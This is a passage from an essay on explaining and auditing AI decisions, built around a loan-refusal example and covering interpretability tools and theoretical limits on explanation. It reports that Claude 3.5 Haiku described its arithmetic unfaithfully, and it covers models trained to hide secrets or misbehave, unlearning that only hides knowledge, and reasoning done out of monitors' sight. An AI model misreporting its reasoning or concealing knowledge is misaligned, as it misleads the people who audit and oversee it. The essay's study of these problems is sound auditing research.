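For example, the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph led from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin". When they replaced the model's activity for Texas with its activity for California, it answered "Sacramento". A graph like this is better evidence than a plausible story because other researchers can test it on the model.

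The same model gave a false explanation of how it did a sum. When it added 36 and 59, one path estimated the total while another worked out that the last digit was 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught at school of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. That method also gives 95, so checking the explanation against the result could not have shown that it was false.

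Anthropic's graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and even a successful graph showed only part of what happened. Understanding the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human effort, and a loan file may run to many pages. The graphs also don't explain why the model attended to one part of the text rather than another. A graph of a refusal might show that the words "two open loans" led to an idea like "heavy debt" and then to "refuse", without showing why the model attended to those words rather than to the sentence about savings.

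### Models that put activations into words

Researchers have also trained language models to describe activations, which takes less work for each case. These models, called *activation oracles*, receive another model's activations and a question about them in ordinary English. An auditor might supply the activations from a refused application and ask, "Does the model represent this applicant as born abroad?"

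*Activation Oracles* (2025) tested whether such models could reveal information that did not appear in the text. In one test, the researchers had trained a model to hint at a secret word without stating it, and the oracle had to name the word. In another, the oracle had to detect that extra training had made a model misbehave. The oracles could recover some of this hidden information, even though they had not been trained on activations from specially altered models.

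An auditor could apply activation oracles to a loan file without building a new tool for every question, but the oracles are hard to rely on. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists invented details, vague answers and the lack of any way to verify faithfulness among their problems. It also notes that activations often contain enough information to reconstruct the surrounding text. An oracle could therefore work out that the application mentioned 3,000 euros a month and two open loans, and then guess that debt was the problem. That would sound right, but anyone with the application could have made the same guess. Tests with a secret word are more informative because the text doesn't contain the answer.

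A *natural language autoencoder* learns to describe activations without needing questions and answers to learn from. It has two parts. The verbaliser *V* turns an activation *h* into a written explanation, and the reconstructor *R* tries to recover the activation from that text alone. Training raises the similarity between the original and the reconstruction:

$$\max_{V,R}\ \cos\bigl(R(V(h)),h\bigr)$$

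Here cos measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, with 1 for a perfect match. Even mismatched activations may look somewhat alike, so *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) adjusts the score for this:

$$\tilde r=\frac{\cos(\hat h,h)-\text{floor}}{1-\text{floor}}$$

The reconstruction is *ĥ*, and the floor is the average similarity between reconstructions and activations other than the ones they reconstruct. With a similarity of 0.85 and a floor of 0.40, the adjusted score is (0.85 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40), or 0.75.

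A high score doesn't mean the explanation is true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while being wrong about what the activation does. Suppose the verbaliser described everyone with a short time at their address as a farmer. The reconstructor, trained alongside it, could learn that "farmer" stands for a short time at the address and recover the activation perfectly. The lender would then wrongly tell an office worker that being a farmer had counted against them.

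*Train the Model, Not the Reader* examined 1,517 claims from one autoencoder's explanations to see what the score implies about each claim. It argues that the score doesn't measure how sensitive the model is to reversing a claimed fact, such as whether an applicant has open loans. An overall score of 0.75 therefore doesn't mean that 75% of the claims are correct, or that any particular claim mattered to the model.

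In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that more training with the usual method made explanations more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also added more unsupported details. The reward does little to encourage the verbaliser to express uncertainty accurately. Two explanations may fit different sets of possible activations and still receive the same reward, because the reconstructor's best single guess is equally good for both. Lek and colleagues therefore proposed a version of the method that models the whole range of activations compatible with a text.

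Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, designed tests closer to an auditor's work. One checks whether an explanation can show that a hint misled the model, and another checks whether it can show that the model silently made something up. They improved the results by using activations from several layers and positions, and reduced the number of false claims. All the results improved early in training, but long training could make some worse. A regulator would therefore need to test the exact version of the tool that an auditor used.

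### How readable are the networks?

If auditors could interpret individual neurons directly, they would depend less on a second model's description of them. Most researchers had given up on interpreting single neurons because each one seemed to respond to unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in an early image-recognition model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons to give each concept its own uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts.

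In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread this evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped establish the older view, but he now thinks that most neurons group related things. For example, one neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". These look unrelated unless one has followed the neuron's development. In preliminary checks of one open language model, he estimated that about 90% of neurons have one main job, if their positive and negative activations are counted separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as "one thing" and on the cutoff for weak activations.

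In the technical companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied in another open model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. A second model could use a description to judge with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would respond to a passage. However, the test used random text for comparison, which made it easier than telling apart two similar loan applications. Simulating the neurons from their descriptions made up for 73% of the recoverable damage from switching them off, so the descriptions left out more than a quarter of the neurons' effect.

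Anthropic reached a compatible result by looking at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron was active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs are unrelated, but the neuron added "John" in both cases. They also found that facts are spread across many neurons, though most of those neurons represent related ideas.

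*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) quotes other researchers who were less impressed by Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford considers it little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings.

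Model size still matters. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token, or fragment of text, if its prediction error may rise by no more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 per token. For an application of 500 tokens, that makes about 143 million activations.

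An explanation of one refusal may need far fewer of those neurons, because most help predict parts of the text that have no bearing on the decision. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that tracing an answer took about as few neurons as it did the specially trained building blocks that researchers had preferred. The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, because Cammarata's evidence concerns whether individual parts are understandable, while inneratom-ai counted how many parts are at work. An auditor could have a good description of every neuron and still be unable to explain a decision that depended on thousands of them.

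Several activations together can also mean something different from what each means alone. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, added the same pattern of activity to a language model at four strengths and produced four different behaviours. In a second experiment, two patterns each produced one behaviour, but their sum produced an unrelated third. Hewitt deliberately searched for these patterns, so they may not be typical of what the model does by itself. Even so, they show that a stronger signal for "risky borrower" may not simply mean more of the same judgement.

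*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises a different doubt. Interpretability research began partly as a way to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour, including in situations unlike the training data. A description that works on ordinary text may fail for an unusual application, and people with unusual applications are probably the ones who most need an explanation.

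According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding models by breaking them down into components, but now works more on near-term safety problems, such as finding out what a model was "thinking" when it misbehaved. A court would ask a similar question about a refusal. The work has become more urgent because newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without a written chain of thought, so a lender that keeps only the reasoning text may now be keeping less of the evidence.

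### Who checks the checker?

The Etzionis asked who would guard the guardians and admitted they had no new answer. They hoped people would at least keep an off-switch for both kinds of program. People could use it to stop a bad system, but it wouldn't help a refused applicant find out whether the auditor's report is right.

A second AI system helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first:

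$$P(\text{undetected error})=P(\text{error})\times P(\text{auditor misses it}\mid\text{error})$$

Suppose the lender's model gets 10% of its files wrong. An AI auditor that misses one in ten of those errors leaves mistakes in 1% of the files. If the auditor was trained on much the same text and shares the model's assumptions about who is a good borrower, it might miss six in ten and leave mistakes in 6%. A third system with the same background would probably agree with the other two, so its agreement would prove little. The earlier finding that models from different companies explain each other's answers almost as well as their own suggests that they share many assumptions.

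This problem is especially hard to avoid with activation oracles. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) explains that the usual oracle is a copy of the model under examination with some additional training. That probably makes the activations easier for it to interpret, but it also makes the checker closely related to the system it checks. The paper examines blind spots for particular concepts, where the information is present in the activations but the oracle does not report it. If an auditor asks whether religion played a part in a decision and the oracle answers no, religion may have been irrelevant, or the oracle may be unable to report it.

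Testing the auditor on models with deliberately planted faults is more useful than adding more AI systems, which doesn't solve this problem. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared the neurons of specially trained models with those of the original versions, which helped an auditor find behaviours that the training had hidden. They also tested methods meant to make a model forget dangerous cybersecurity knowledge, and found that most appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. An auditor that only asked the model questions could have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The same check would be worth making if a lender claimed to have trained its model to disregard religion.

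Planting faults also lets a regulator measure the auditor's error rate. Suppose a regulator prepares 100 lending models and hides a penalty for newcomers in 50 of them. The auditor flags 45 of the faulty models and 5 of the sound ones, so it is right 90% of the time. But if one real lender in ten uses such a penalty, an audit of 1,000 lenders would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 90. Half of the flagged lenders would be innocent, so a flag would justify an investigation but would not be proof. Real faults may also be harder to find than planted ones.

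American federal courts already ask similar questions about expert evidence. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told judges to consider whether anyone has tested a method, what its error rate is, what standards govern its use, whether other experts have reviewed it and how widely they accept it. Varying thousands of applications does well on these criteria because the method is simple and its uncertainty is easy to calculate. An activation oracle does badly because there is no established error rate for a claim such as "the model thought this applicant was foreign". An attribution graph falls in between. Experts can test it by intervening in the model, but they would have to do so for the particular refusal, and three in four graphs don't give a satisfying answer.

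The choice of auditor also matters, because a bank that can try five auditing systems and submit the most favourable report has the same freedom as a bank that can choose among explanations. A court could appoint the auditor, or require both sides to agree on the auditing system, the test cases and the threshold for a finding before anyone runs the test.

Tools that read activations are most useful for suggesting what to test. Suppose an oracle indicates that the lender's language model treats certain surnames as a sign of foreign birth. The auditor swaps the surnames in 2,500 applications, leaves everything else the same, and finds that approvals fall by 5 percentage points. The lender's expert can repeat the test on the same version of the model. If approvals fall again, the court can rely on the result without trusting the oracle.

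## Is full transparency possible even in principle?

The invented lender's one line of arithmetic is complete, faithful and understandable all at once. With a large model, an organisation can usually manage only two at a time:

- It can publish every weight, which is complete and faithful, but nobody can follow it.
- It can describe the whole model with a few simple rules, which people can follow, but the rules will be wrong about some applicants.
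- It can tell an applicant that it would have approved them at 4,800 euros a month. If it has tested this, the statement is faithful and understandable, but it covers only a small part of what the model does.

Several arguments claim to show that nobody can ever have all three for a complex system.

### What an explanation may leave out

Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training. Reading 100 billion of them at one per second would take about 3,170 years, so nobody will understand a model that large by reading its parameters. But a car contains far more atoms than that, and a mechanic can still explain that it won't start because the fuel pump has failed. The mechanic can ignore the atoms because any working pump would get the car going.

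The same test works for a decision, so an explanation can leave out whatever would not have changed the result. The refused applicant's income and time at the address guarantee a refusal, because the score would be below 0 even with no loans. Whether an explanation is complete depends on the question it answers. A letter that gave only those two facts would fully explain why the score was below 0, but it would not fully explain the score itself, because the loans took off another 1.2 points.

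Size is also a poor guide to complexity. A table that lists every whole number up to 100 billion next to its double is enormous, but one short sentence describes it completely. Whether a trained model has a similarly short description is an empirical question that current tools for looking inside networks can only partly answer.

### Yampolskiy's argument

The computer scientist Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that advanced AI systems will make some decisions that nobody can explain both accurately and understandably. His argument runs as follows:

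1. Suppose a neural network uses 100 facts about a mortgage applicant. A list of all the facts and weights is accurate but useless to a person.
2. An explanation that gives only the top one or two facts is understandable but inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed.
3. A good explanation would have to be shorter than the model without losing anything relevant, which amounts to compressing the model without loss.
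4. Some information cannot be compressed. There are eight strings of three binary digits but only seven shorter strings, counting the empty one, so no method can give each of the eight its own shorter label.
5. Some decisions therefore have no shorter explanation that loses nothing. A system could stick to decisions it can explain, but it would sometimes have to pass up the best one.
6. Even an accurate explanation may be too long or too difficult for any human. People can hold only about seven items in short-term memory.

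Yampolskiy limits his claim to superintelligent systems that work in new and unrestricted fields. He accepts that a program for noughts and crosses is fully explainable, and puts other systems on a spectrum between the two. His argument therefore doesn't show that a bank's scoring model is unexplainable, even though he uses a mortgage as his example.

Step 2 treats every omission as an inaccuracy, but the explanation "Your income and your time at the address were enough for a refusal" is entirely true even though it omits the loans. Many of the 98 facts may have moved the score without changing the result.

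The counting in step 4 shows that some strings can't be shortened, but not that a particular model is one of them. A long series of coin tosses almost certainly can't be shortened much. A trained model's description may be easier to shorten, because the model has to pick up regularities in past cases to predict new ones, but nobody knows by how much.

Yampolskiy also uses Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which says that some true mathematical statements have no proof within a given formal system. He reasons that if explanations are like proofs, some decisions have no explanation. But when a model refuses a loan application, the record of its finite calculation always proves that it did so. Yampolskiy has in mind a more ambitious explanation, one that proves the decision was correct, as when a chess program shows that sacrificing its queen forces checkmate in 12 moves. No lender, human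 or machine, could give that kind of proof that an applicant would not have repaid.

The argument about human limits is stronger. Suppose a model refuses applicants who score below 0. One applicant starts at 1, and 10,000 small facts about them each subtract 0.0002, leaving a score of −1. No single fact matters much, and the shortest list that guarantees a refusal contains 5,001 of them. The only honest summary is that many small facts added up. No person or tool could find a short list of facts that explains such a decision. The argument can't show how often real models decide this way.

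### A theorem about complete explanations

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, proved a more precise limit. They showed that four conditions cannot all hold: the task is complex, the AI performs well, the explanation is short, and the explanation is completely faithful. By "completely faithful" they mean that a computer could use the explanation to work out the probability of every possible output, as precisely as anyone likes. Leaving out some small terms, their result is

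$$-\log_2 Q(y\mid x)+\text{length}(e)\ \ge\ C(y\mid x)$$

Here *x* is the input, *y* is the output the AI should produce, and *Q* is the probability the AI gives to *y*. The explanation *e* describes what the AI does with *x*, and its length is measured in bits. The term *C* is the Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces *y* from *x*.

In the proof, someone who has the explanation knows how likely each output is, and needs only a short code to pick out *y*. If the AI gives *y* a probability of 1 in 1,024, the code is 10 bits long. The explanation and the code together work as a program that produces *y*, so their combined length can't be less than that of the shortest such program.

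Suppose the right answer has a complexity of 10,000 bits, and the AI predicts it well enough that it can be encoded in only 2,000 bits using those predictions. The explanation then needs at least 8,000 bits. At 7 bits per character, that is about 1,100 characters, a long paragraph that most people could read. The theorem never requires an explanation much longer than the output, because a program can contain the output. This minimum length may be large for a detailed image, but it is close to zero for the single word "refuse". "The model refuses this application 90% of the time" would count as a completely faithful explanation, although it gives no reason for the refusal.

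Suzuki and Wang conclude that regulation should assume that explanations will never be completely faithful, and aim for the parts that matter in practice. That advice is sensible, but their theorem doesn't support it for loan decisions. Like the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues on feature attribution, it rules out less than its paper's title suggests. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) also rejects absolute transparency as an aim, but argues that organisations still have legal and moral reasons to try to interpret their systems.

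### What no program can decide

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, is about what programs do rather than how people wrote them. If a property of behaviour, such as "it sometimes refuses an applicant", is true of some programs and not others, no single method can correctly determine for every possible program whether it has that property.

No method can always tell whether a program will refuse an applicant. This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no method can always tell whether a program will finish or run forever. Someone could write a program that carries out an arbitrary calculation and then refuses an applicant, so that the refusal happens only if the calculation finishes. A method that could always detect refusals could therefore also tell whether any calculation finishes, which Turing proved impossible.

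The theorem rules out an auditor that works on all programs, but it doesn't prevent anyone from explaining one particular model, especially one that always finishes and accepts a limited range of inputs. If a lender's model uses 30 yes-or-no features, there are about 1.07 billion possible applicants. A computer that checks a million a second could test them all in 18 minutes, which would let an auditor answer any question about the model's decisions.

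With 100 such features, a computer that checks a billion applicants a second would need about 40 trillion years. The answers exist, but this method is too slow to find them, so the practical question is whether there is a faster one.

### The shortest sufficient reason

A sufficient reason is a set of facts about an applicant that guarantees the decision, whatever the other facts are. For the refused applicant, income and time at the address together form a sufficient reason. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) worked out how hard it is to answer questions about explanations like this for different kinds of model with yes-or-no features.

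| Question | Weighted sum | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that would reverse the decision? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Does this set of facts guarantee the decision? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| What is the shortest set that guarantees it? | Easy | Hard | Harder still |
| How many of the possible applicants with these facts would pass? | Hard | Easy | Hard |

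"Easy" means that the computing time grows at a manageable rate as the model gets larger. "Hard" means that, under assumptions most computer scientists accept, no method can keep that growth manageable in the worst case.

For a weighted sum, the program works out how much changing each fact could raise the score. It then drops facts from the reason, starting with the least important, as long as refusal remains certain. In the lender's formula, it can drop only the loans, which could add at most 1.2 points to a score of −1.8.

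Features in a decision tree can interact, so a program looking for the smallest set of features that settles one applicant's decision may have to search through a huge number of combinations, although it can check each one quickly. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) explains that neural networks are harder still, because there are just as many combinations and even checking one is hard. Surprisingly, the same paper found that for both trees and neural networks, it is easier to find the smallest set that settles the decision for every applicant than the smallest set for one applicant.

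These results support the view that simple models are easier to explain, but they concern the worst case and the shortest reason. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees*, note that for a tree it is easy to find a reason from which no fact can be dropped without losing the guarantee. A different reason may be shorter, but no law discussed so far requires the shortest. The task becomes hard again if the reason only has to hold with a certain probability, such as 95%, though Arenas and colleagues suggest that existing software may cope in practice. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) reports that a simple method for finding the shortest reasons seemed to work well on fifteen datasets.

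Barceló and colleagues don't claim that computing time is the right measure of how well people understand a model. A computer can easily answer questions about a decision tree with a million branches, but no applicant could read the tree.

### Computational irreducibility

The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can find its result faster than by going through every step. His examples include rows of black and white cells that change according to a simple rule and soon form patterns that look random. If a language model were irreducible, no summary could predict all its decisions, and the only complete account would be the calculation itself.

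But an auditor can check a counterfactual without a shortcut by running the model twice, however complicated its steps are. Language models also don't seem to be irreducible in every respect, since the short explanations that Mayne and colleagues tested helped observers predict a model's answers.

### Reasons not to disclose everything

Even where a complete account is possible, disclosing it may harm someone. *Algorithmic decision-making based on machine learning from big data* considers several objections to full transparency, including that people could lose privacy when datasets become public, applicants could game the rules, and companies could lose their competitive edge.

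The privacy objection is strongest for training data, because a full account of how a lending model was trained would include the records of past borrowers. Even a single explanation can reveal private information. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) reproduces a sample explanation for a driver who wants car insurance. It compares the driver with "Claire", a 38-year-old customer who sometimes broke the speed limit and later had an accident. If Claire were real, the insurer would be telling a stranger about her driving record.

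Gaming matters most when people can change a feature without changing what it is supposed to measure. If applicants learn that a model favours formal language, as two of the models in Arcuschin and colleagues' study did, they can rewrite their letters without becoming any more likely to repay. Paying off a loan, by contrast, does reduce a borrower's debts. Secrecy is therefore easier to defend for fraud detection than for an ordinary credit score, and a lender worried about gaming might do better to remove features that are easy to fake.

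Trade secrets are harder to protect than they seem. Huang and Grote warned that enough answers would let someone copy a model, and for the lender's formula the three counterfactuals given earlier are enough, if the reader knows that it is a weighted sum:

| Monthly income | Years at address | Open loans | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 euros | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3,600 euros | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3,000 euros | 11 | 2 | 0 |

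The first two rows show that two loans cancel out 1,200 euros of monthly income, or 600 euros each. The first and third show that nine years at an address count as much as 1,800 euros of monthly income, or 200 euros for each year. A competitor could then predict every decision the lender makes. The same method would work on a model with thousands of parameters, but it would take far more answers.

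All three objections are mainly to publishing the material. They are much weaker against showing it to a court or regulator in confidence, as the Court of Justice's procedure for trade secrets allows.

### Seeing is not the same as knowing

Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, question the assumption behind these demands that people who can see inside a system will understand it and can then control it. They list ten ways this can fail. An organisation can release so many documents that nobody finds the important ones. A system may change after someone has inspected it. Disclosure also leaves individuals to find the information, interpret it and act on it, and it achieves little if nobody has the power to make the organisation change.

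They recommend looking across a system as well as inside it. For the invented lender, that means asking who chose the threshold, who bought the data, what the loan officer does with the score and who benefits from the result, none of which is recorded in the weights.

Other research supports parts of their argument. According to *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025), too much information makes people worse at detecting a system's errors. *Transparent to whom* argues that holding an algorithm accountable requires a critical audience, meaning people able and willing to examine it. In CK's case, the expert appointed by the Vienna court filled that role. Muralidharan and Savulescu argue that revealing an algorithm's inner workings isn't the best way to make procedures fair or decisions contestable.

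This is a good argument against relying on disclosure alone, but a weak one against disclosure itself. Ananny and Crawford accept that looking inside a system can give useful insight. The Houston teachers needed the secret calculation behind their scores, which they could not have learned by looking across the school district.

### Do people know their own reasons?

So far, the standard for an explanation has been what a machine could ideally provide, but people may not meet that standard either. Nisbett and Wilson report the best-known evidence in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). They asked 52 passers-by to choose the best of four pairs of stockings, which were identical. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked directly, almost everyone denied that it had influenced them.

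In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later named a detergent. Pairs like this raised the frequency of the expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. The students gave reasons such as liking the Tide box and almost never mentioned the word pairs.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often don't observe how they reach a decision, but guess from shared ideas about what usually causes such decisions. One of their experiments supports this particularly well. Students read a sad passage from a novel, some with a description of a baby's messy crib and some without. The description made no measurable difference to how moving they found the passage, but 86% of those who had read it said it made the passage more moving. Students who had not read it gave almost the same answer when asked to predict its effect. Language models seem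 to do largely the same, since they explain one another's answers almost as well as their own.

These experiments don't prove that people never know their reasons. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and they admitted that some participants might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They also thought that people often report correctly when the real cause is obvious and plausible. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that researchers have misread the stockings experiment, which doesn't show that introspection is untrustworthy. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, call the legacy of Nisbett and Wilson's article mixed, because researchers cite it constantly but no research programme has continued its work.

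A loan officer may well know that an applicant's income was too low, but the evidence suggests that the officer is less likely to know whether the applicant's accent or clothes also affected the decision.

### A double standard for machines?

Zerilli and colleagues argue that many proposals demand more transparency from AI than anyone expects from people. In 2018, for example, a UK House of Lords committee said that no AI system should have a substantial impact on someone's life unless it can give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions.

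People normally explain their actions by their beliefs and aims, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls taking the intentional stance. If Mary stays at home on Saturday because she is saving for a house, that reason explains her decision, and a list of her brain states would not explain it better. Zerilli and colleagues support a right to explanation, but they want AI decisions explained at this everyday level, such as which factors counted most or what would have changed the result. They think the standard of explanation should depend on the stakes, not on whether a human or a machine decides. They would accept a stricter standard for AI if AI became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

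The British Psychological Society (BPS) describes research that makes a similar argument, that people overestimate how well they understand human decision-makers, so holding more accurate algorithms to a stricter standard could do harm. The society points out that the argument depends on evidence that the algorithms are more accurate.

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a stricter standard for machines with two arguments. One uses the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. A faulty sensor misreported the plane's angle, and an automatic system pushed the nose down. An everyday explanation might be that the system "believed" the plane was climbing too steeply, but this leaves out the most important fact, that the designers had made the system depend heavily on one sensor. Engineers can find and correct such a fault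 in a machine, but nobody can do that with a brain. People also choose how to build machines, which makes them more responsible for the results.

Günther and Kasirzadeh's other argument concerns systems that have no everyday explanation. An image-recognition network might depend on a complicated combination of pixel values that people have no word for. It would then be misleading to say that the network "believes" something about dogs. They conclude that people have to explain such a system by its design.

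The argument from the crash is convincing, and it also applies to lending. If a model refuses people because a data feed failed and recorded their income as zero, they need to know that the feed failed. The other argument is weaker, because a design-level account of an unreadable network is just the same numbers that nobody could understand. It may be a better argument against using such a network to make decisions about people.

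Günther and Kasirzadeh also mention in passing that people, unlike machines, have a right to privacy. An employer that scanned a manager's brain after every rejection would violate the manager's rights. An auditor who protects the applicants' data can run a model 1,000 more times without violating anyone's rights.

### What the law accepts from a judge

Appeal courts review a judge's written reasons, not the private thoughts behind them. Zerilli and colleagues point out that a judge may settle on a fair outcome first and then look for precedents to support it. In common-law countries, appeal courts interfere with a judge's discretion only within narrow limits. They are also reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was believable, because that judge saw the witness in person. The losing side often needs permission to appeal.

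The law can't verify what was in a judge's mind, so it compensates with rules that don't depend on knowing. A judge with a financial interest in a case normally has to step aside, and nobody has to prove that the money would have influenced the ruling. Hearings are usually public, and both sides can answer the evidence before the judge decides. A lender may want the same freedom as a judge in giving reasons, but it offers applicants few of these protections and has a financial interest in every decision.

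The law sometimes demands more of ordinary officials and employees. American credit rules require accurate reasons whether a loan officer or a model made the decision. This is formally the single standard that Zerilli and colleagues want. But a regulator can rerun the model, while to check the officer's reason it has only the file, the officer's word and any pattern in the officer's other decisions.
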